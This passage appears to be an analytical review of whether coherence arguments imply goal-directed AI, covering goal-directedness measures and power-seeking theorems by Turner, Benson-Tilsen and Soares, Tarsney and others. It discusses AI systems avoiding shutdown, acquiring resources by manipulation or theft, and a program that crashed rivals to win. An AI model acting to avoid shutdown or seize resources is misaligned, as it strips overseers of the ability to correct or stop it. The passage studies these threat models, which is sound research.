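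An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without acting against its preferences. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats the same point from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour: a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every system. Capable AI systems probably won't be indifferent to most things, but that is a further assumption, and it requires deciding how much indifference is too much.

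Odd beliefs can also make the fruit trader's choices coherent. Suppose it wants to keep its money but thinks that anyone who refuses a trade has to pay a fine of one pound. Then paying three cents is better than paying the fine. Since we observe only a limited number of choices, we can always find some set of beliefs that makes them sensible. Bales says in a note that limiting the utility function therefore isn't enough, and suggests that we might also assume that an AI's probabilities roughly follow the evidence.

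Finally, an agent never returns to exactly the same state. Ngo's traveller who goes round in a circle comes back slightly older and with new memories. Suppose you refuse an ice cream, then accept the same offer a second later. The second time, the outcome you choose is having an ice cream *and* remembering that you turned one down, which wasn't available the first time. Most people would still call your choices inconsistent because this difference doesn't matter to us, but no axiom requires an AI to ignore it.

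Ngo concluded that the claim "advanced AI systems will look coherent" has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans find important, assume reasonable beliefs and rule out too much indifference. Once we make those assumptions, the theorem adds little. He would rather drop formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is more openly subjective.

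One reader tried to save the formal version by treating two histories as the same outcome unless some process that shapes agents, such as a designer or natural selection, is likely to favor one over the other. No such process is likely to favor one exact random sequence of robot twitches over another, so no utility function can reward one sequence alone. This looks like the best repair available. Like Broome's principle, it restricts which histories count as different outcomes, but it relies on the distinctions real selection processes make instead of on what is reasonable. That makes it more useful for predicting which machines will exist. It also gives up the idea that we can learn anything from coherence alone, because the conclusions now depend mostly on facts about designers and selection.

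### Agents and devices

Researchers have tried to define goal-directedness so that it excludes trivial cases. The twitching robot is a good test of such a definition because it should not count as goal-directed, and a thermostat is another because people disagree about whether it does.

Under Fernandez's test, a system is agent-like if the shortest way to predict it is to treat it as a utility maximiser. This rules out the twitching robot, but the thermostat is harder to classify, because "turn on the heating if the room is below 20 degrees" and "keep the room close to 20 degrees" are about equally long. Fernandez notes that two people who use different programming languages will disagree about how agent-like a system is by no more than a fixed amount. That amount may not matter for a complicated system, but it could easily change the answer for a thermostat. A commenter on *Comment on Coherence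 arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* raised the more practical worry that we would have to work out how an AI system behaves to find out whether the best model of it is a utility maximiser, and then we could probably see directly whether it would deceive us.

The same idea has a probabilistic version. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a utility function together with the assumption that the system more or less maximises it. If the two kinds start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

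$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where M<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, gave to the system's actions, and M<sub>d</sub> is the same for the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, that probability was about 99.9%. The triangle was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. When it moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was an agent was 8%, mainly because neither kind of explanation predicted its movements well.

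This test classifies the twitching robot as a device, whether it repeats one movement or moves at random. But the experiment only included goals of reaching a balloon, so Shah's utility function was not among the candidates. Orseau and colleagues also discuss a general version that considers every computable utility function and gives shorter ones more weight. They noticed that if device explanations are penalised for computing time but agent explanations are not penalised for planning, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggested penalising the length of a utility function twice as heavily. That may well give the right answers, but we would be adding the penalty because we already know which answers we want.

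Orseau and colleagues agree with Dennett, the philosopher whose work inspired theirs, that a thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. They consider the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead to be clearly an agent. It only reacts to the board, but describing its mechanism would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is a very short description. So their test, like the "as if" reading of expected utility, doesn't require a system to contain any plans.

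### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. A system is goal-directed toward a utility function U to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it is trying to maximise U. Since an agent can pursue a goal badly, they don't assume perfect play. For each level of success at U, they take the most random policy that reaches that level. Then they see which of these policies best predicts the real one, π, and subtract what we would get by guessing:

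$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information available at each decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and π′ ranges over the most-random policies.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, which has an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69. The score is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its failures are just as hard to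 explain as an accident.)

The same formula applies to a thermostat. Suppose the room is cold or warm with equal probability, and that heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone gives a comfortable temperature. A working thermostat always makes the right choice, so it scores 0.69 toward comfort, the same as the successful mouse. If its switch jams so that it always heats the room, it scores 0 toward comfort. But if we search over all utility functions of the temperature, we will find one that rises without limit as the room gets hotter, and the jammed thermostat scores 0.69 toward that one.

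Whether the twitching robot counts as pursuing an outcome also depends on what we measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 toward anything it can't affect, so a robot whose twitches change nothing we care about scores 0. They also admit that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score toward its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. They avoid this trivial result by letting us leave the actions out of the target, which means excluding part of the path by hand, as we had to with the fruit trader.

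The score still can't distinguish a goal from a twitch with side effects. A robot that always twitches left, and so keeps nudging a cup to the left, scores as highly toward the cup's position as a robot that wants the cup there. We could tell the two apart by putting the cup somewhere else. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, since a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after we change the circumstances and a spurious one may not. For now, their score applies only to the circumstances where we measure it.

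Rajcic and Søgaard question how the target is chosen. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, perhaps even cream cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each possibility gives a different variable and may give a different score. They also point out that a score of 0 is ambiguous, because in a maze with no cheese every mouse scores 0 toward cheese, even one that is desperately searching for it. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

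In their 2025 paper, Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal always depends on a choice by the observer. We can describe even a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. They suggest that usefulness for prediction might be a good principle for choosing, but they leave open how to defend one principle against another. We can still measure goal pursuit under this view, because MacDermott and colleagues' score is an exact number once we have fixed the variables. If we are worried about an AI system's effect on its own off-switch, for example, we know which variable to look at.

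Looking inside the system may move the choice, but it doesn't remove it. Xu and Rivera tried this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method as training classifiers on the internal activations of models trained with sparse or dense loss functions, and treating sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. Somebody still has to decide which training runs count as examples of having a goal.

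A more recent measure takes the goal as given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a system does on a task with how well it could have done by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the system used its full ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. If the twitching robot can deliver parcels but twitches at random instead, it scores about 0 on delivering them. A working thermostat can do only one thing and does it every time, so it scores 1. The score separates motivation from ability, which MEG doesn't do, and it has made tests of language models possible. But it measures only how hard a system tries at a task we have chosen, not what the system would pursue if nobody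 had set it a task.

### Would it help to know that an AI maximises utility?

Suppose someone proved that every future AI system will act as if it were maximising expected utility, but didn't tell us which utility function each one has. Bales treats the claim that this knowledge would be useful as a separate premise from the claims about money pumps, and rejects it. Any behaviour fits the description, so we couldn't rule out anything the system might do.

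Bales proposes limiting the utility functions we are willing to attribute to AI systems. The limits have to describe the systems that people will actually build, which means giving up the original hope of predicting the behaviour of advanced AI from almost no assumptions. He mentions two possible sources for these limits. If future systems descend from current techniques, we can study current systems. More abstractly, successful agents may tend to have simple utility functions, perhaps because simple ones are easier to compute with. Either way we would be relying on facts about AI, and he wonders whether we might then learn more from those facts than from the utility model. He would still use the model, but alongside others, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness.

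This seems right, although we can predict some behavior without knowing an AI's goals in full. If we know only that it ranks final holdings and wants more money, we can predict that it won't knowingly waste three cents paying to get its own apple back. We can't tell from this whether it will try to get everyone else's money, because an AI with modest needs could satisfy both conditions and stop after one apple.

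Bales thinks the argument for the more worrying prediction might need utility functions that are *broadly scoped*, meaning they apply over long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. His example, which resembles Omohundro's chess robot, is a function that gives 1 for every game won, with no limit on where or when the games are played or how many the system should try to win.

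## Which utility functions make power and survival useful

The chess robot has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, but the twitching robot doesn't. Coherence allows both utility functions, so we need to ask which kind is more typical. Several mathematical results suggest that we should expect an AI to protect itself even if we know only that it maximises some utility function, but each result depends on what the function ranks.

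### Shuffling the rewards

The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It is about an agent that lives in a world with finitely many states and always knows which state it is in. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the highest possible total reward over time. The reward depends only on the state, so the result doesn't cover Shah's utility function unless the states record the agent's actions.

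Suppose the courier robot can either switch itself off permanently or roll into a hallway, from which it must enter one of three rooms and stay there forever. If the robot cares only about the long run, only the reward of its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states (off and the three rooms). Being off gets the 4 in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of these reward functions.

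We can also see this without counting. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the first room makes going to that room best. This swap pairs each function that favours switching off with its own function that favours staying on, so functions that favour switching off can't outnumber those that favour staying on. The same argument works in any environment where, after we relabel the states, the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another.

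To define "most reward functions", Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. They basically claim that at least as many favour the action that leaves more options open as favour the alternative, so "most" can mean exactly half. They count each shuffled function once, although they note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

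They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here γ is the discount rate, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions R. V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the highest discounted total the agent can get starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

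Optimal agents don't always seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of just one third. For the remaining reward functions, the action that leads to more power is a detour.

### Why patience matters

A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>. If γ is 0, the robot compares being off with being in the hallway and ignores the rooms, so exactly half of the shuffled functions favour each choice. The rooms matter most when γ is close to 1. For example, if the reward per step is 3 for being off, 0 for the hallway and 4 for the best room, the robot stays on only when γ is above 3/4.

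Some of the paper's results hold at every discount rate. If the robot could also wait in the hallway for ever, we could swap the reward for being off with the reward for the hallway. Any reward function that favoured switching off would then become one that favoured staying on, however impatient the robot was. But few environments contain options that match this exactly. The broader theorem, which covers avoiding shutdown, sets the discount rate γ to exactly 1, so the agent maximises its average reward per step and ignores temporary rewards.

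Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that never changes, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run results. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues also show that an action that gains strictly more power at a discount rate of 1 still does so at rates slightly below 1, but they leave open whether it's usually optimal at those rates. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. All of these results are about optimal policies, though Turner later extended the counting argument to other decision-makers, including satisficers.

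The same effect appears in computer chess. When programs that assigned random scores to the positions at the end of their search played each other, the ones that looked further ahead consistently won. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest score, so these programs tended to choose moves that left them with more legal moves later, and such moves are often good in chess.

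### Actions or only observations

Alexander Turner, the lead researcher on the theorems, later applied them to coherence. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, every coherent preference ordering corresponds to a utility function, and shuffling the outcomes in either shuffles them in the other. So if most shuffled versions of a utility function favour staying on, most shuffled versions of the preferences do too. We can therefore infer something about what an agent will do from its coherence, but this depends on what its preferences rank.

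Suppose the courier robot is in a deterministic environment and first chooses whether to switch off or stay on. At each of the next three steps, it issues a command to go left or right. If it's on, it moves one metre in that direction along a corridor and sees its new position. If it's off, the command does nothing and it sees only darkness.

If the robot ranks histories that include its actions, each choice can lead to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. We can pair each history that starts with switching off with one that starts with staying on, and swap their utilities. This turns every function that favours staying on into one that favours switching off, and vice versa, so equally many shuffled functions favour each choice.

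If the robot ranks only what it observes, the eight histories after switching off become one, because it sees darkness whatever it commands. There are still eight histories after staying on, because each series of commands produces a different series of positions. If all nine have different utilities, then in 8/9 of the shuffled functions the best history requires staying on. If the robot cares only about its final state, staying on gives it four possible final states (one or three metres to the left or right) and switching off gives it one.

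| What the robot ranks | Possibilities after switching off | Possibilities after staying on | Share of shuffled functions that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Final state only | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

The gap between the second and third rows grows over time. After 50 steps there are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible observation histories but only 51 final positions. In line with this, Turner found that the tendency to stay switched on is strong for utility functions over observation histories, moderate for rewards that depend on states, and absent for utility functions over histories that include actions. He proved the last claim only for worlds without chance, but he expected a similar result in worlds with chance.

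The first row is a tie only if commands from a robot that is off count as actions. If they don't, only one history follows switching off, and the count is 8 to 1 even when histories include actions. Shah's objection doesn't depend on this convention, because it doesn't involve counting functions. The second row also becomes a tie if the robot observes every command it gives, even while it's off.

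Turner concluded that coherence arguments are sometimes enough, depending on what the agent's coherent preferences rank. Shah treated the choice of what to rank as an additional assumption. They disagree mostly about wording, since the four axioms leave that choice open.

### When extra resources must help

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove what an agent will do if its utility function meets certain conditions, rather than using counting to estimate what a random utility function is likely to favour. They divide the universe into regions, where the agent spends resources to act. Some actions produce more resources. Each region gets a score that depends only on its final state, and the agent maximises the sum of these scores. This excludes preferences about actions or about how a region reached its final state.

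Suppose the courier robot has fuel for three parcels, but five are waiting, and each delivery is worth 1 point. A neighbour's woodpile could fuel the other two deliveries, and the robot doesn't care what happens to the woodpile. The theorem says that every optimal plan takes resources from it, provided that three conditions hold:

- The robot can collect the wood using only spare resources, and gets back whatever it uses.
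- The wood provides the extra resources that the better delivery plan needs, at the times it needs them.
- The better plan has a strictly higher utility than the best plan that uses no outside resources. Here it scores 5 instead of 3.

If only three parcels were waiting, the third condition would fail, since more fuel wouldn't raise the robot's score. The robot might still take the wood, because doing so wouldn't lower its score.

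Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region it takes resources from. If the state of the woodpile can change the robot's utility by at most 1 point, the robot still takes the wood, because two more deliveries are worth 2 points. If the woodpile can change its utility by 3 points, the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will take the wood.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their model with a toy universe made of bits. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one. An agent that wants 1s everywhere except in one region will burn nearly every bit in that region, as long as there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If it wants 1s in that region too, it still interferes there, setting nearly every bit to 1 or burning it. They take this as a warning about an AI that cares about the place where people live but doesn't share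 people's values.

These theorems don't require a random utility function, so they avoid some of the objections to Turner's. But an agent whose utility stops rising after three parcels can satisfy all four coherence axioms and still fail the third condition. So we need evidence beyond coherence to conclude that more resources would help an agent get what it wants.

### Comparing options without knowing the goal

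Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that needs neither rewards at every step nor a universe divided into regions. His agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events, and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. He simply assumes that it maximises expected utility, and is sceptical of the usual argument from sure losses. Its utility function is random in a sense that requires three things:

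- Shuffling utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely they are.
- Every set of utility functions with a non-zero volume has some chance of containing the agent's function.
- The chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

Suppose the robot can take a pass that opens floors 1 to 3 or one that opens floors 1 to 4. It cares only about which floor it reaches, and each of the four floors is equally likely to be its favourite. If its favourite is the fourth floor, it takes the second pass. Otherwise either pass will do, and it tosses a coin. The probability that it takes the second pass is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose an option that adds possibilities and removes none.

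He also gives a stronger condition that makes the choice almost certain. The better option must extend what the agent can achieve in every direction. Extra money or computing power might do this if it raised the agent's chance of success at whatever it wanted. An agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get such an option.

Survival fits this framework with a little idealisation. An agent that no longer exists can't affect what happens, whereas a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result, so surviving never rules out an outcome. This assumes that outcomes don't include how they came about. If outcomes are histories that include actions, switching off and staying on but doing nothing lead to different outcomes, and neither option allows every outcome the other does.

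Most real choices also involve giving something up. A pass for floors 1 to 3 opens more floors than a pass for floors 4 and 5, but it doesn't open those two. Tarsney tries counting one option as more powerful than another if relabelling the outcomes would make the first include the second. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful option, but not always more likely. He proves that no measure of power that random agents tend to favour can rank every pair of options, so we often can't predict a choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

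### Real goals are not shuffled

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its utility function. He considers an agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Many shuffled versions of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its own values. The shuffled versions would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

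To show why this needn't be so, he imagines being able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He strongly prefers to help. Three quarters of the ways to shuffle his values among these options would put a crime first, the same share as for the robot with three rooms. But this doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes wouldn't make it more likely. An AI that learns its values from reasonably good training might be in a similar position.

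I think this is a serious problem for any argument that treats the count as a forecast. We could give the shuffled functions different probabilities, perhaps by treating simpler functions as more likely. Shah at first thought the results would survive this, since a shuffled function is just the original plus an instruction to swap some outcomes. He withdrew the claim after a commenter pointed out that the instruction might have to describe the whole environment to find the right swap. If the instruction takes 100 bits, and each bit halves a function's probability, the shuffled function could be 2<sup>100</sup> times less likely than the original. It might have a shorter description of some other kind, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

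Turner also came to think that shuffling rewards freely among states was unrealistic. Designers usually reward a few features, such as points scored, rather than every state separately, so we should ask whether swapping the weights on those features gives another goal that someone might plausibly specify. He imagined a strategy game that rewards an AI with a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. A well-trained AI learns to stay alive and collect any resource with a positive weight, but if all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away. Few designers would choose only negative weights, so in this case considering what designers would choose makes power-seeking more likely than counting the possible weightings would suggest.

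In 2023 Turner went further, saying that his essay on histories was correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to making AI safe. He objected that it treated reward functions as if they were an AI's goals, and that real policies are not optimal.

### Is this the dangerous kind of power?

Even if we could expect an AI to seek power in the formal sense, it might not be a threat. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will pursue power. The third is that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently and catastrophically loses control of its future. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the theorems mostly support the first. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals,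 but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Turner's definition of power measures how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of goals. An AI that wants to save whales can seek this kind of power, so seeking it doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown explains why we might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower people, but not why it would try.

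Thorstad also suggests replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the AI does nothing but count sheep. The AI can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, then by Turner's count most reward functions favour going there, and we could make a dangerous AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible AI would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, we can no longer assume that its values are equally likely to fall in any order, and the original count against shutdown relied on that assumption too. This seems a sound objection to counting states. It doesn't affect the chess robot, which has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because it can't win games in either.

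The philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with random desires and reached more limited conclusions. He found that they tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. He found no similar tendency toward the other means on Bostrom's list. A preference for more choices also needn't lead an AI to disempower people, because doing so might leave it with fewer agents to interact with, and therefore fewer choices.

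Gallow also warned that it's easy to define power so that its usefulness is a tautology, for example as the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his first two theorems are elementary, but thinks they are still informative because they cover survival and free information and show when an agent would take risks to gain power. They don't show how much harm the agent would accept in the process.

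Whether an agent takes resources depends on what else it values. The robot in the woodpile example was certain to take the wood only when the extra deliveries added more utility than any harm to the woodpile could take away. For the same reason, a person who needs money might not rob a bank. But a model that scores only final states can't include a concern for fairness, which depends partly on how those states are reached.

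## What avoiding money pumps requires: efficient use of resources or a final goal

Theorems about power start with an agent's utility function and work out what would be useful to that agent. Money pump arguments also depend on what the agent values. Bales defines an exploitable agent as one that will accept trades leading to a guaranteed loss of some *valued* thing. The fruit trader ends up three cents poorer whatever else it wants, but we can't say that anyone has exploited it until we know that it values money.

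### When giving money away is not a mistake

One reader of Shah's essay thought that coherence arguments imply some degree of goal-directedness, since they imply that nobody can get you to give them unlimited money for nothing. Shah replied that no theorem says this. You might give money to a friend because you think they share all your aims and, being more capable, would use it better than you. Or you might value your friend's happiness and find that giving them money with no strings attached is the best way to increase it. The reader then clarified that he meant theorems that take "no limitless dollar sink" as an axiom. That may be a reasonable axiom for many agents, but it's a claim about what they want, and the other four axioms don't imply it.

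Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more ordinary example. You pay an airline to fly you to Paris and then to fly you home. Like the fruit trader, you are back where you started with less money, and the airline could claim to have money-pumped you. You aren't worried, because you wanted to visit Paris and then come home.

Suppose each ticket costs 100 dollars and the visit is worth 500 dollars to you. Then you are 300 dollars better off than if you had stayed at home. If you had cared only about where you were at the end and how much money you had, the same two tickets would have been a pure loss of 200 dollars. The airline's records are identical in both cases. (Grace uses the trip to explain Shah's argument, which she goes on to dispute.)

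Counting lost time instead of lost money doesn't avoid the problem. Yudkowsky's note about time depends on the agent having something else it wants to do. An agent with no other use for its time loses nothing by cycling through the same options.

### One price per life

Yudkowsky's hospital example tells us what the agent values, and then the argument works well. Robert, the administrator with 100 million dollars to spend, wants only to save as many lives as possible, and he counts every life equally. The Arbital essay gives three of his options:

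| Purchase | Cost in dollars | Lives saved | Cost per life in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene | 10,000 | 100 (expected) | 100 |
| A dialysis machine | 100,000 | 3 | about 33,000 |
| A liver for Johnny, aged five | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert buys the liver and turns down the dialysis machine. If he cancelled the liver and bought the machine, he would save three people instead of one and have $900,000 left over. If he also paid for the nurses' training, he would save 103 people for a total of $110,000. So we know he isn't saving as many lives as he could, even if we know nothing about how he makes decisions.

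The general argument takes only a few lines. Suppose Robert buys A, which costs c<sub>A</sub> and saves n<sub>A</sub> lives, and refuses some or all of B, which costs c<sub>B</sub> and saves n<sub>B</sub>. Suppose also that A costs more per life than B, and that he can buy either in small amounts. If he moves x dollars from A to B, the change in the number of lives saved is

$$x\left(\frac{n_B}{c_B}-\frac{n_A}{c_A}\right),$$

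which is greater than zero because B saves more lives per dollar. He has spent the same amount and saved more people. If he is already saving as many people as possible, no such move can exist, so nothing he buys costs more per life than anything he refuses. We can then choose a price that is at least as high as the most he pays for a life and no higher than the cheapest life he refuses. He behaves as if he had put that price on every life.

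The price may not be unique. If Robert accepts every option below 500,000 dollars per life, refuses every option above 600,000, and has no options in between, then 510,000 and 590,000 both fit his choices. If he can't buy part of an option, there may also be no exact price, even though he is doing as well as he can. Suppose he has 4 million dollars left, and one option would save 15 lives for 5 million. That is only about 333,000 dollars per life, but he can't afford it, so he saves 8 lives for 4 million, at 500,000 each.

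The same reasoning applies inside a single machine. Under what Omohundro calls the "resource balance principle", a system should divide its resources so that a little more of any resource would add the same expected utility in every use. For example, suppose a chess robot would win 0.03 more games on average by spending another hour on openings, but only 0.01 more by spending it on endgames. If it moves an hour from endgames to openings, it would win about 0.02 more games on average without using extra time.

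### Where the goal came from

We judged which purchases were wasteful by assuming that Robert wanted to save lives. Suppose instead that he values a ten-year-old's life at five times a seventy-year-old's. He moves 100,000 dollars from a programme that saves eight old people to one that saves two children. Six more people die, which would make this a mistake if he counted every life equally. But by his own standard he comes out ahead, because the two children count for 10 units of value and the eight old people for 8.

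Yudkowsky replies that we can recognise some waste when an agent cares about several things, even without knowing how much it cares about each. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No consistent exchange rate fits her trades. But Yudkowsky adds that this result is worse only if apples have some positive value to her, and the argument doesn't show that they do.

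The hospital argument also applies to a Robert who cares only about how many brass plaques have his name on them. If a plaque costs him 25,000 dollars through a marble lobby and 100,000 through a new ward, he should move money from the ward to the lobby. An efficient Robert would then have one implicit price per plaque.

Or he might think that a hospital should treat patients strictly in the order they arrived. If Johnny came first, Robert pays a million dollars for the liver and refuses the dialysis machine. He knows that moving the money would save more people, but it would also break the rule. Judged by this process preference, he has made no mistake.

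One reviewer of Shah's essay thought Yudkowsky had only ever meant that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. The hospital example is good evidence for that claim, but it gives no reason to think that an agent without a goal will acquire one.

### Thrift, acquisition and final goals

Coherence alone doesn't show that an AI won't waste resources, that it will want more resources, or that it has a goal it wants the world to satisfy. These are separate conclusions, though it's easy to move from one to the next.

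*Thrift* means not knowingly ending up with less of a resource when you could have kept more and been no worse off in any other way you care about. It follows from coherence if we add that the agent would rather keep the resource than lose it, and that it doesn't value the act of spending it. The agent only needs to prefer keeping the resources it already has. Suppose a woman has exactly the £4 she needs for the bus home and wants nothing else that money can buy. She won't pay a penny to trade in a circle, because £3.99 won't buy a ticket. But she wouldn't cross the road to pick up a fifth pound, because she has no use for it.

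An agent can avoid money pumps and still be bad at keeping its money. Bales points out that people usually take advantage of each other by means other than money pumps: fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and powerful countries make threats. An agent that satisfies all four axioms could still lose everything in any of these ways.

*Acquisition* means trying to get more resources than you have. To conclude that an agent will do this, we also have to assume that having more resources would raise its expected utility by more than getting them would lower it. Suppose Robert can still save lives for 500,000 dollars each after spending his whole budget, and a fundraising campaign would cost 1 million dollars and bring in 3 million. If he wants to save as many lives as possible, he should run the campaign, because the extra 2 million would save four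 more people. If he cares only about doing the best he can with the budget the hospital gave him, he has no reason to run it. He would spend the original 100 million in the same way with either goal, so we can't tell from his efficient spending whether he would try to raise more.

Omohundro treats efficiency and acquisition as separate drives and gives different reasons for them. An efficiency improvement uses resources once and then benefits the system for the rest of its life. He argues that a system will want to acquire resources early, so that it can use them for longer and stop others from getting them first. This could lead it to explore space, or to take what it wants by trade, manipulation or theft. The woman with the bus fare has no such reasons to acquire more, since she already has all the money she can use.

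A *final goal about the world* is an outcome preference that an agent holds for its own sake. We can't infer that an agent has one just because it saves or acquires resources, since agents may value a resource for different reasons. A miser wants coins because he likes having them. Robert wants dollars because they save lives. A monk wants candles so that he can say his prayers properly every night, whether or not the prayers change anything. None of them will knowingly waste what they have, and all of them may try to get more, but only Robert is trying to change anything beyond his own possessions and conduct.

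An agent that saves a resource for later prefers a later world state in which it still has the resource to one in which it doesn't. So the money-pump argument includes a small outcome preference from the start, because we assumed that the agent would rather have the three cents than not. To infer a larger goal, we need to know what the agent would use the cents for.

The reverse inference, from a final goal to efficient use of resources, is much easier. If an agent has a final goal about the world and resources help it reach that goal, it has a reason to use them efficiently. If more resources would still help and aren't too hard to get, it also has a reason to acquire them.

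### A chess program that considers only legal moves

Consider a program that searches the legal moves in a chess position and plays the best one. Suppose for simplicity that it plays perfectly. It gives each position a value of 1 if it can force a win, ½ if it can force only a draw, and 0 if it will lose against perfect play. It never makes a move that lowers this value, even to capture pieces its opponent offers, so no series of exchanges on the board can leave it with a worse result than it could have forced.

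The program pursues nothing outside the game. It can't choose to buy more memory, insult its opponent or stop someone from shutting it down, because none of these is a legal chess move. It never compares them with moving a knight, so it has no preferences about them that could be inconsistent. Nobody can money-pump it either, because it has no money and no way to accept an offer. Real chess engines don't play perfectly, but they also choose among legal moves, and they play much better than any human.

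*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, reads Omohundro as claiming that an AI of the kind we already have, a computer whose goal is to win at chess, will threaten anything that stands in its way. That isn't true of the program just described, which is of a kind we already have. But Omohundro gave his chess robot a utility function that counts games won in the real world, and assumed that it could act there. Both machines may be perfectly coherent, but they differ in what they can choose and what they rank.

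The limited program only ranks positions in the game it is playing. It would probably win more games if it took over the rest of the computer, but missing those wins is a loss only to someone who wants them. The program's owner may well want them and buy a better computer.

A program that considers only chess moves could still have effects outside the game. One commenter on Shah's essay gave the example of a program that learns how widely to search. Suppose it searches so widely early in a game that it fills the computer's memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs, which frees memory for a better search later. If the program wins more often as a result, training will reinforce the habit, even though the program has no model of other programs. The commenter compared this to a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm learned to win at tic-tac-toe by making the board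 so large that its rivals crashed.

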